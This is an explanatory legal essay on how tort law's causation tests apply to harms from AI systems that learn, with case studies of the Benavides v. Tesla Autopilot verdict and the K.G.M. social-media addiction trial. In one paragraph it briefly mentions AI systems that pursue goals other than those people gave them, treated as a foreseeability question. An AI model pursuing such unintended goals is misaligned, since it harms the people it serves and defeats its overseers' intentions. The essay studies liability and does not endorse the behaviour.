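# Legal Tests of Causation and Harm Done by AI Systems That Learn

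## How courts decide what caused a harm, and what changes when a system learns

Tort law lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused them harm. In negligence, the most common kind of claim, the plaintiff (the person suing) must show that the defendant failed to take the care the law required (a breach) and that this breach caused the harm. Causation is often harder to prove than breach, and it is even harder to prove when an AI system was involved, because the system's behaviour may have changed between the breach and the harm.

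Courts decide causation in two stages. They first ask whether the breach made a difference to what happened, which is the question of factual cause. If it did, they ask whether the harm is close enough to the breach for liability to be fair. Lawyers call this second question proximate cause, legal cause or scope of liability. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court kept the two apart, treating factual cause as a matter of what actually happened and proximate cause as a matter of "policy and pragmatic judgment." Some courts have been less careful to separate them. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, blame much of the confusion in this field on lawyers who use causal words for both.

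American courts take much of their vocabulary from the Restatements of Torts, which set out the rules of tort law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes them. They are not statutes, but courts often adopt their wording. In the current version, the Restatement (Third), sections 26 and 27 cover factual cause and sections 29 and 34 cover scope of liability.

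The plaintiff must prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so the defendant wins if the probabilities are even. Several court decisions collected with the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction on causation, require a judge to take the case away from the jury if the probabilities are at best evenly balanced. However, the plaintiff does not have to rule out every other explanation.

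One exception is section 28 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which moves the burden of proving causation to the defendants when the plaintiff has sued everyone who wrongfully exposed her to the risk, has proved that at least one of them caused the harm, and cannot reasonably prove which. For example, if two hunters fire carelessly towards a third and one pellet hits him in the eye, each must show that the pellet did not come from his gun. This rule could help someone hurt by one of several careless companies' products. It does not help a plaintiff who faces a single company and cannot prove that more care would have changed the outcome, which is the usual difficulty in cases involving AI.

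### Factual cause

Courts ordinarily use the but-for test of section 26, under which conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. To apply the test, a court imagines a careful act in place of the careless one, with everything else unchanged, and asks whether the harm would still have happened.

*Doull v. Foster* shows that plaintiffs can prove a breach and still lose. Laura Doull went to her doctor's practice three times in the spring of 2011, short of breath. The nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, attributed this to asthma and allergies. Doull actually had blood clots in her lungs, and she died in 2015 from complications of the disease that followed. The jury found that Foster had been negligent in missing the clots, but that her negligence had not caused the harm. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already months old by May 2011, and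 that a correct diagnosis that spring would not have changed the outcome.

The jury compared Foster's actual care with proper care by Foster, not with a world without Foster. Likewise, if a company's wrong lies in training an AI system badly, the comparison is with the same system trained well, and the plaintiff gains nothing by proving that the harm would not have happened without the system.

A harm can have more than one but-for cause. The plaintiffs in *Doull* argued that when a harm has several possible causes, no single one can be "the" but-for cause, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court called this a mistaken belief. For example, a speeding driver, a wet road and a pedestrian stepping out can all be but-for causes of the same crash. Each is one if the crash would not have happened without it.

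The test does fail in one situation, which lawyers call overdetermination. In the standard illustration, two people each carelessly start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have burned down. Because the house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, neither fire is a but-for cause. Both people therefore escape liability, and the owner is worse off than if only one of them had been careless. Section 27 of the Restatement stipulates that where each of several acts would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the others, each counts as a factual cause. Massachusetts judges now tell juries a version of the story with two campfires and a hunting lodge, which appears in *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), a model jury instruction.

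Section 27 gives the right answer about the fires but little reason for it. The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") explains why that answer is right. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré had developed a largely identical test in *Causation in the Law*, and *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces how the legal scholar Richard Wright built on their work and that of the philosopher J.L. Mackie. Later writers cite the statement in Wright (1985), *Causation in Tort Law*, that a condition is a cause of a result if it was a necessary element of some set of actual, earlier conditions that was sufficient for the result.

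In the case of the house, the first fire, the dry timber, the wind and the house's position in the fire's path were all present, and together they were enough to destroy it. Without the first fire, the remaining conditions in that set would not have been enough, so the first fire was necessary to the set and is a cause. The second fire is a cause for the same reason, as part of its own set. NESS allows a court to leave the other fire out of each set, whereas the but-for test requires it to imagine removing one fire while the other is still present.

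The same method handles harder cases. Suppose there are three small fires, any two of which would burn the house down. No single fire is a but-for cause, but each is a necessary part of a sufficient pair. California courts also treat such partial combinations as multiple sufficient causes. Or suppose an arsonist burns the house down at noon, and at one o'clock a flood arrives that would have swept it away. This is preemption, in which one cause does the damage before another can. The house would have been gone by evening anyway, so the arson seems to fail the but-for test. Under NESS, the arson is a cause but the flood is not, because the conditions sufficient for the flood to destroy the house include a house still standing at one o'clock, and the house had already burned down.

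Wright and Puppe treat the but-for test as a corollary of NESS that works only when the harm is not overdetermined. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars thought Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. The analysis is less precise than it looks, because ordinary English leaves open what counts as a "sufficient condition", as Halpern (2018) remarks in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. Juries rarely hear of Wright's analysis. The Restatement describes a "causal set" of necessary conditions, but the Massachusetts court adopted that only as an aid to thought.

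Juries in some places hear a different phrase, "substantial factor". The first two Restatements introduced it for cases of merged fires and then, unhelpfully, applied it to negligence in general. California still uses it, and its Judicial Council's jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges leave that sentence out when there are independent causes, each sufficient alone to produce the harm.

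The sentence can decide a case. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles, and the company presented evidence that the collision would have broken them even without the defect. California's Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to a specific instruction on that point. So in most Californian cases the two tests give the same result, and the softer wording is unlikely to help a plaintiff who would have suffered the same harm anyway.

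Critics say the phrase "substantial factor" lets a defendant whose conduct plainly was a but-for cause argue that its part was not "substantial". They also say it lets a jury shocked by gross carelessness skip the question of whether the carelessness caused the harm. Hart and Honoré thought little was gained by putting such an indefinable idea even to a jury. Massachusetts dropped the phrase in *Doull*, except in asbestos and other toxic-exposure cases, which the court left for a later decision. By that court's count, more than two-thirds of American jurisdictions require but-for causation in most cases.

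British courts use a similar test, material contribution, under which a breach counts as a cause if it added more than negligibly to the harm. The leading example is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A foundry worker developed lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources at work, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. Nobody could show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source. The House of Lords still held the employer liable because that dust had materially contributed to the disease. English courts have since placed conditions on this and other departures from the but-for test.

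### Proximate cause

Factual causes run back without end, so the law has to limit how far back liability extends. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a chapter of teaching materials, gives the example of a driver, Dante, who carelessly backs into Priscilla's Porsche in a car park. Priscilla turns out to be a trauma surgeon. She reaches the hospital late, a less experienced intern treats her patient, and the patient dies. Dante's carelessness may well be a but-for cause of the death, but a court must still decide whether he is liable for it.

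Under section 29 of the Restatement, an actor is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Careless reversing is wrongful because it can damage cars and injure pedestrians, not because it might deprive a hospital of a surgeon. A court following section 29 would therefore probably hold Dante liable for the repair bill but not for the death.

Many courts reach the same result through foreseeability, asking whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of this kind. Because the test concerns the kind of harm, under *Motor Vehicle Negligence* the plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant could have foreseen the exact manner in which it occurred. A man who hands a loaded gun to a child should expect a shooting, whoever the victim is and however unusual the angle of the shot. If the child drops the gun on her foot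 and breaks a toe, he can fairly reply that the gun's weight is not what made it dangerous to give to a child.

An event that comes between the breach and the harm is a superseding cause if it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. Wright (2025), in *Causation and Legal Responsibility*, reserves the idea for harm that occurred only because of highly unexpected or extraordinary conduct or events. Suppose a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, and an earthquake then brings down the hospital ceiling on her. The driver is liable for the broken leg but not for the injuries from the ceiling, even though she would not have been in the hospital if the driver had not hit her.

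Section 34 of the Restatement applies the test of section 29 when a force of nature or someone's independent act also caused the harm. The first actor is still liable for harms within the risks that made the conduct wrongful. A later wrongful act, even a crime, therefore does not automatically break the chain of causation. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) describes a lower court's reasoning in a claim against a cab company by a man who had gone to a driver's rescue. The lower court reasoned that an intentional or criminal act does not break the chain if the act was foreseeable and the harm fell within the expected risks. This matters a great deal for AI because a user, an attacker or the victim often acts after the system has produced its output.

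The argument that the harm would have happened anyway can also be raised at this stage. Wright and Puppe describe a limit on responsibility for cases where the injury would almost certainly have resulted from some other condition for which nobody is responsible. The flood that arrived an hour after the arson is an example. The arson is still a cause of the loss, but the flood may be a reason to make the arsonist pay less for it.

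### Four ways an AI system's behaviour varies

All these tests were developed for objects that stay roughly the same. A court can usually find out how a brake behaved in March by examining it in June. This may not work for an adaptive AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions towards a goal and whose behaviour can change after release. People often say that such a system "learns", but the word covers several things with different consequences for proof.

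Developers, the companies that build or train a system, release updates. Most current systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the network on data. An update may replace the weights, or only the standing instructions or filters around them. Either way, the developer chooses to change the system's behaviour, and the date is known. The version on sale at the time of the trial may be a poor guide to how the version that did the harm behaved, but an expert can run the old version again if the developer has kept it.

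Systems that keep learning from use are different because they may have no release date. A system that recommends videos can adjust its own weights as people click, so its behaviour on Tuesday depends partly on the developer's design and partly on what millions of users did on Monday. Unless someone saves a snapshot, Tuesday's version is lost once the weights change again. A developer can also argue, with some truth, that nobody at the company chose what the system became, although somebody did choose to let it learn from clicks.

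A chatbot's behaviour can also change through memory. Its weights may stay fixed while the text it works from grows to include the conversation so far and any notes that the software has stored from earlier sessions. After three months of messages, it may give a user an answer that it would never give a stranger who typed the same question. The model has not changed, although it looks to the user as if it has learned, and deleting the stored text restores the original behaviour. Tests that consist of short, fresh conversations can miss the problem entirely. Of the four cases, this is the one where causation is easiest to prove, provided that the deployer (whoever put the system to use) has kept the logs.

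Finally, a language model's answers depend partly on chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random. The same version can therefore give a safe answer on one attempt and a dangerous answer on the next, even if the conversation is identical. If a dangerous answer has a 1 per cent chance on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A court therefore needs to know how often the conversation produces a dangerous answer. A company engineer who reruns the fatal conversation once and gets a harmless reply has shown almost nothing, and so has a plaintiff's expert who reruns it until a dangerous answer appears.

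These sources of variation combine. A single harmful reply may come from last week's update, a long memory and an unlucky draw.

### Why the output appeared, and whether the breach mattered

A court applying the but-for test needs to know whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. Much of the writing on AI liability starts from a different problem, the "black box", which is that nobody can see why the system produced a particular output. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that AI companies often say they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. That may be true, but it concerns why the model produced the output, rather than whether proper care would have prevented the harm.

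Explaining why a model produced an output is neither necessary nor sufficient for proving that a breach caused a harm. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose, and any careful pharmacy would have installed a simple check that blocks doses above the maximum on the label. The patient can prove but-for causation without knowing why the model produced that number, because the check would have blocked it. Now suppose researchers trace the number to a misprinted table in the training data, but the breach was a failure to test the chatbot in Spanish, and the patient wrote in English. The full explanation does not help the patient prove that the breach caused the harm.

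Courts have handled this gap for decades in cases about toxic substances. The American Law Institute notes that the biological mechanisms of disease are often complicated and hard to observe, and that courts rely instead on studies comparing people exposed to a substance with people not exposed. The law does not require an explanation of the mechanism, though one can be excellent evidence. For example, an explanation that traces the bad dose to a file the developer should have deleted comes close to proving the claim.

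Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, reaches a similar view from a European perspective. Kim describes such harm as "AI-mediated" rather than AI-caused, so the causal inquiry runs from human conduct through the system to the harm. On this account, the main difficulty is that many people contribute to a system, each far removed from the injury. This seems right, and it makes the opacity of the model a secondary problem.

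An AI system's opacity also need not make the harm it causes unforeseeable. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that the defendant need only have been able to foresee the category of harm, and argues that this is generally possible with present systems. Lior is more cautious about systems that pursue goals other than the ones people gave them. Experts constantly warn of such failures, but the particular failure is very hard to predict, so whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how generally the court describes the risk. Lior would have courts describe it in general terms, since companies release these systems knowing of the problem. But if the risk is described as "the system may misbehave", every harm an AI system could do is foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer limits liability.

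### The system that nobody built

The missing dose check was an easy case because a court can picture the same chatbot having the same conversation with one extra filter. But the alleged breach often happened earlier, in the choice of training data or the testing before release. The careful alternative is then a different model that nobody has built.

Herbosch considers a developer whose agent falls below industry standards and makes an error that hurts someone. The victim will find it hard to prove that better training would have prevented this particular error, because even a well-designed and properly trained agent sometimes makes harmful errors. Claims against deployers meet a similar obstacle. If the breach was to rely on an agent at all, the alternative is usually a person doing the job, who can also make mistakes.

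The American Law Institute's 2005 draft of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* explains that in toxic-exposure cases, courts generally let a jury find that a substance more likely than not caused the plaintiff's disease if exposure more than doubles the rate of that disease. If exposure multiplies the rate by R, one of every R cases would have occurred anyway, so the share due to exposure is (R − 1)/R. At R = 2 that share is exactly one half, which falls just short of "more likely than not", so the plaintiff loses.

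Suppose, with invented figures, that a carelessly trained agent makes a dangerous error in 3 of every 1,000 tasks and a carefully trained one would make it in 2. Careless training raises the risk by half, but two of every three victims would have been hurt anyway, so the probability that carelessness hurt any given victim is one third. On these figures alone, every victim would lose in court, although the developer's breach certainly injured a third of them. This assumes that better training only removes errors. If it would also have added new ones, carelessness caused a larger share of the injuries. According to the same draft, a group rate applies to an individual only to the extent that the individual resembles the group, and a plaintiff with a long, strange conversation history may resemble nobody in the test set.

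Herbosch thinks tort law can handle this uncertainty, because medical negligence cases raise the same doubt about what proper treatment would have achieved. In those cases, some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery rather than for the lost recovery itself. Herbosch would extend such rules and treat good logging as part of a developer's or deployer's duty of care, but concedes that victims outside medicine will struggle under current law. The uncertainty is comparable, but medical cases have better evidence. The expert in *Doull* was testifying about a known disease, which other doctors had diagnosed in other patients. No one can observe how a model that was never trained would have behaved unless someone pays to train it.

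Testing alone doesn't prevent harm, so a plaintiff who relies on a breach in testing has to show that proper testing would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have responded effectively, by delaying the release, retraining the model, or adding a warning that this user would have heeded. When the system keeps learning from its users, the difference between what happened and what would have happened grows every day. A better-trained version would have shown those users different things, they would have responded differently, and it would have learned from those responses instead. An expert who wants to testify about what that version would have done on the day of the harm has to work out how the users would have behaved as well as how the system would have.

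## Benavides v. Tesla: a distracted driver and a driver-assistance system

*Benavides v. Tesla* raises the same questions about a system that did not learn. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's set of driver-assistance features, ran a stop sign while looking for his phone, and in August 2025 a jury in Miami held the company partly liable for the death that followed. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot accident. The jurors faced the difficult question of what the driver would have done in a different car, but they did not have to work out what the software would have learned in other circumstances.

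### The crash

Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the main pretrial ruling. On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends in a T-junction a few miles from his home. He had switched on Autopilot, whose cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on such roads. He then pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode the cruise control but left some other features running.

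McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds of travel at that speed.

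The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm about them nor braked. The two sides never agreed on which features, in particular automatic emergency braking, were still working after McGee pressed the pedal.

Autopilot checked that drivers were paying attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, the steering feature shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the fatal drive and was one warning away from a second.

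### What the jury had to imagine

The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo, went to trial only on strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care. The defect takes the place of the breach, so the but-for test compares the car Tesla sold with the same car without the defect. Florida lets plaintiffs prove a design defect without proposing a better design, by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. But-for causation is still hard to prove without describing a better design. The plaintiffs in this case presented the jury with claims of three design defects and a failure to warn.

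The plaintiffs first argued that Tesla should have used geofencing, which disables a feature outside approved locations. The owner's manual said Autopilot's steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it in places like Card Sound Road. To find that the lack of geofencing caused the crash, the jury had to believe that McGee would have kept his eyes on the road if he had been steering himself. The plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, admitted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed anyway, and that drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign. Judge Beth Bloom still let him testify, because an expert's opinion needs a reliable basis but doesn't have to be certain.

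Their second complaint was about driver monitoring. Moore proposed that a strikeout should disable Autopilot for a week. McGee had struck out earlier in the drive, so under that rule he would have been driving manually when he reached the junction. Tesla replied that week-long lockouts would have changed the timing of all his earlier strikeouts, and that nobody could say whether Autopilot would have been available that night. Judge Bloom called this argument persuasive but left it to the jury.

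As a fallback, Moore argued that the threat of losing Autopilot for a week would have made McGee drive more attentively. This argument is better because it does not depend on the date of any lockout, and because McGee plainly hated being without the feature. But Moore's supporting "empirical study" consisted of undocumented conversations with other Tesla owners.

The plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, said that a camera watching the driver's face would have measured attention better than a sensor in the steering wheel. On this theory, the jury had to believe that a camera would have detected McGee looking down and got him to look up in time. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the monitoring played no part in the crash because the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs treated the same fact as proof of the defect,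 because McGee had passed the sensor's check while his eyes were on the floor.

The third alleged defect was the car's failure to warn or brake after detecting the obstacles. Moore testified that a prompt warning or automatic braking would have prevented the collision or at least reduced its speed. Braking is the only remedy that would not have depended on McGee's response. A warning would have left him little time to react. One of the detections that Cummings listed was of a stop sign 61 metres ahead, a distance the car covered in about 2.2 seconds. If the collision would still have happened at a lower speed, the defect was a but-for cause of the death only if Benavides Leon would have survived the slower impact.

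Tesla answered that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. It said the detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not steer or brake. Its expert drove a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo at targets to show the limits of the technology. Judge Bloom excluded the daylight tests, in which the cars approached the rear of a target at 25 mph, and admitted the night tests, in which they approached the side of a vehicle at about 60 mph. On appeal, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane risks stopping for phantom hazards and being hit from behind. That risk is a reason to doubt that the design was defective, but it does not bear on whether braking would have spared these two people.

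For the failure-to-warn claim to succeed, the jury had to believe that McGee would have driven more carefully if he had been better informed. His testimony supported both sides. He had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car, but he also knew that it was his job to watch for stop signs. Tesla argued that he had never read the owner's manual, and that under Florida law an inadequate warning cannot be the cause of an injury if the user did not read it. The law makes an exception if the manufacturer's own failing kept the user from reading the warning, and the plaintiffs relied on it because the manual existed only on the car's touchscreen. But according to Tesla, McGee had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either, which makes it doubtful that a paper manual would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' complaint about the alerts inside the car does not depend on whether he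 would have read a manual.

Judge Bloom did exclude one of Moore's causal opinions, that better training for owners would have reduced the risk, because Moore had not said what the training should have contained or why it would have helped. She admitted a similar opinion from Cummings, who had tied it to what McGee said he expected the car to do.

### How one death can have two causes

Tesla's main defence was that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and it had plenty of evidence for this. McGee had admitted fault on the night, both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided or mitigated the collision, and even the plaintiffs' evidence indicated that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid it in the last five seconds. Tesla asked Judge Bloom to decide the point without a jury.

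She refused, writing that McGee's admission that he had failed in his responsibilities did not make him the only one responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to prevent the collision. Under Florida law, an injury can have several proximate causes if each is a substantial cause. She cited *Ruiz v. Tenet Hialeah Healthsystem*, in which the state's Supreme Court held in 2018 that a proximate cause need not be the exclusive or even the primary one. (The jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, a case about recommendation systems that learn from their users, was also given the words "substantial factor".) At that stage she was deciding only whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs.

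McGee's carelessness was part of the plaintiffs' own case. They argued that Autopilot made him complacent, which led him to take his eyes off the road to find his phone. Even conclusive proof that he looked away would not refute the claim that Autopilot made him complacent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the driver's distraction as a but-for cause of the crash. It was, but the design was also a but-for cause if a safer car would have kept him attentive or stopped by itself.

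To defeat the complacency theory on factual cause, Tesla needed the jury to think that McGee would have reached for the phone in any car. Cummings's testimony helped Tesla considerably, because she knew of no study showing that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers, and she conceded that it was speculative whether McGee would have used his phone near the junction without Autopilot. Another jury could reasonably have found for Tesla on this evidence.

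The plaintiffs also had to address whether McGee's negligence was a superseding cause. They argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and McGee's appears to have been foreseeable. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers more effectively. Tesla had also recorded McGee's strikeouts. Under the Restatement's approach, a driver's inattention can hardly relieve the manufacturer of liability, because inattention is the risk that makes weak monitoring dangerous. Courts have more trouble when the later act is a suicide or a crime, as in the lawsuits over chatbots.

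Tesla has a better argument if McGee's conduct counts as deliberate misuse. Its motion cites *DZE Corp. v. Vickers* (2020), in which a Florida appeals court held that a jury may not consider proximate cause where the person responsible for the injury intentionally misused the product. "Careless" seems a more accurate word for McGee's conduct than Tesla's "reckless". He pressed the accelerator on purpose and chose to look for the phone, but he was using the car to drive home and expected it to stop for obstacles.

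### Sixty-seven per cent and 33 per cent

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. These percentages divided responsibility for a harm that both had caused. Before it could give Tesla any share, the jury had to find that Tesla had more likely than not caused the harm. The percentages are therefore not probabilities of causation, since a one-third chance that Tesla had caused the harm would not have been enough for liability.

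No formula produces such a split, and the jury gave no reasons. It could weigh McGee's speed and admissions against Tesla's decisions about where Autopilot would work and how closely it would monitor the driver. Tesla called its 33% share contrary to the evidence and said McGee's should be much closer to 100%. It also argued that nobody can tell which theory the jury accepted, so the court must order a new trial if even one of the four lacked sufficient evidence. If the appeals court agrees, offering several theories may have hurt the plaintiffs.

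The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's third comes to $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million is for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and the judgment does not require Tesla to pay his share.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish. Under Florida law, these require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a higher standard of proof than the one for causation. Tesla says its compliance with industry standards rules out both, and that even if punitive damages are allowed, a state cap limits them to three times its share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law firm, filed a brief only on punitive damages. If the appeals court struck out the whole $200 million on these grounds,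 the finding that Tesla was a cause of the death and its $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages would stand.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

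### If Autopilot had been learning

McGee's car ran fixed software on the night of the crash, which simplified the plaintiffs' task more than the length of the litigation suggests. Everyone knew that a geofenced Autopilot would not have engaged on Card Sound Road, so the only doubt was about what McGee would have done. If the monitoring had adapted to him over those three months, perhaps by warning him less as he kept dismissing its warnings, it would also have been unclear what the system would have done.

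The plaintiffs would also have had trouble showing when the defect arose. In Florida, they must show that the product was defective both when it left the manufacturer and at the time of the accident. A car that learned dangerous behaviour from its owner would not have had that behaviour when it was sold. The plaintiffs could reply that the defect was the learning method, or the lack of limits on it, which was there from the start. They would then have to prove that a better method would not have learned the same behaviour from the same driver. Florida also judges a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture, and it is unclear which date would apply to behaviour that arrived in an update two years later.

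A party that re-enacts an accident for a jury must make the conditions similar enough for a fair comparison. If the system had kept learning between the crash and the 2025 trial, a re-enactment even in McGee's own car might have failed that requirement without a saved copy of the 2019 software.

The plaintiffs would then have depended even more on Tesla's records, which they already had difficulty getting. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

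## K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube: recommendation systems that learn from the user

Unlike the Autopilot in McGee's car, Instagram and YouTube learn from the people who use them. Both use recommendation systems, software that predicts which posts or videos will hold a user's attention and shows her those. The predictions depend largely on what she has already watched, liked and skipped. A girl who lingers on dieting videos is shown more of them, and watching those moves dieting videos higher in her feed. After some years, her habits and her feed are each partly a result of the other.

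In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury returned the first American verdict in a lawsuit over social media addiction. It found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for $6 million to a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, report that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that she told jurors she was on social media "all day long" as a child. She blamed the platforms for her anxiety and depression. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Her case was a bellwether, a test case that may guide the outcome of thousands of similar ones. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court is handling the California cases together.

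Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 shaped the argument about causation. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. Judge Kuhl reads it as protecting a platform's decision to carry a harmful video, but not the way the company designs or operates the platform. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore blamed features rather than individual posts, such as infinite scroll, a feed that never ends, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. As a result, the jury had to separate the harm done by the features from the harm done by the content, as well as deciding whether the companies' carelessness had made any difference.

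### Whether such features can cause such harm

In drug and chemical cases, courts divide factual causation into two questions. General causation is whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm in people, or in some group of people. Specific causation is whether it caused the plaintiff's harm. For example, one expert might testify that diesel exhaust can cause lymphoma, and another that it caused a particular railway worker's lymphoma, given how much he inhaled and the other possible causes.

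The defendants in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) asked Judge Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, arguing mainly that none had separated the effects of features from the effects of content. She rejected that argument in September 2025. She reasoned that an expert on general causation must show that the features can cause harm, but need not rule out harm from content. Separating the two for a particular plaintiff is the jury's job. She compared this to jurors deciding how much of a wrongly fired employee's depression came from the firing when the employee was also going through a divorce.

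Separating the effects of the features from those of the content is harder than separating the effects of a firing from those of a divorce. A firing and a divorce are separate events, and jurors know people who have been through only one. But K.G.M. never used the features without any content. Defence lawyers asked one of the experts, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, to name a study in which two groups saw the same posts through different features. Bagot could not name one offhand, and explained that content is "sort of intertwined with the features."

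Judge Kuhl answered that many of the studies had found harm whatever the participants were watching, which suggests that the cause was something all the feeds had in common. This answer is weak because, if most teenagers' feeds contain some upsetting material, a study that ignores content will also pick up the effects of that material. The defence lawyers described the right experiment, but the companies control both the features and the feeds, so they are much better placed than Bagot to run it.

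California's standard for admitting experts does not require that experiment. In *Garner v. BNSF* (2024), a state appeals court let experts testify that diesel exhaust had caused a man's lymphoma, even though no study had linked the two. A year earlier, in *Onglyza Product Cases*, another panel upheld the exclusion of an expert who relied on a single study of a diabetes drug, which warned that its result might be a false positive. Judge Kuhl found that Gary Goldfield, another of the plaintiffs' experts, had much broader evidence than the expert in *Onglyza*. Goldfield had reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether a correlation is causal. The defendants pointed to a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found that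 the literature did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. The judge held that Goldfield was free to disagree with the report.

Feedback makes these correlations hard to interpret, because unhappy children may also turn to their phones more. A cross-sectional study measures use and mood at a single moment, so it cannot show which came first. Bagot accepted that no single study of that kind could support a conclusion about causation. Goldfield also cited research that followed the same young people over time. In one study, those who checked their accounts more often went on to show stronger brain responses when they expected likes. That order of events is consistent with checking causing the stronger responses, but a brain response is not an illness, and the frequent checkers may have been different to begin with.

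Goldfield had treated all the platforms as a group, and YouTube and Snap objected that theirs were different. Judge Kuhl replied that she could not assess this because nobody had given her evidence of which features each platform had "at various times." That gap is serious for a user like K.G.M., because YouTube introduced Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, only in 2020, when she was about 14 and had been using the site for about eight years.

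### Design or content

All four companies then asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if no reasonable jury could accept it. Judge Kuhl denied all their requests in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) of November 5. Meta had argued that infinite scroll only led K.G.M. to content, so any harm came from the content. The judge answered that a feature that drives someone to keep consuming harmful material can itself be a cause of the harm. K.G.M. had testified that the scrolling hurt her and that autoplay contributed to her addiction.

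Meta also relied on K.G.M.'s testimony that she preferred Instagram to Facebook because she liked what she saw there. Judge Kuhl accepted that K.G.M.'s reason for starting to use Instagram might be relevant, but there was also evidence that "the manner in which Instagram interacted with K.G.M. over time" had contributed to her injury. This description is the closest the ruling comes to describing a feedback loop.

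The companies made unusual use of the but-for test, as a ground for immunity. They argued that Section 230 must protect them because there would have been no harm without other people's posts. Judge Kuhl followed earlier decisions, including *Lee v. Amazon* (2022), that reject this reasoning. She was right to, because Section 230 depends on what the plaintiff blames the company for, not on whether other people's posts were also a but-for cause.

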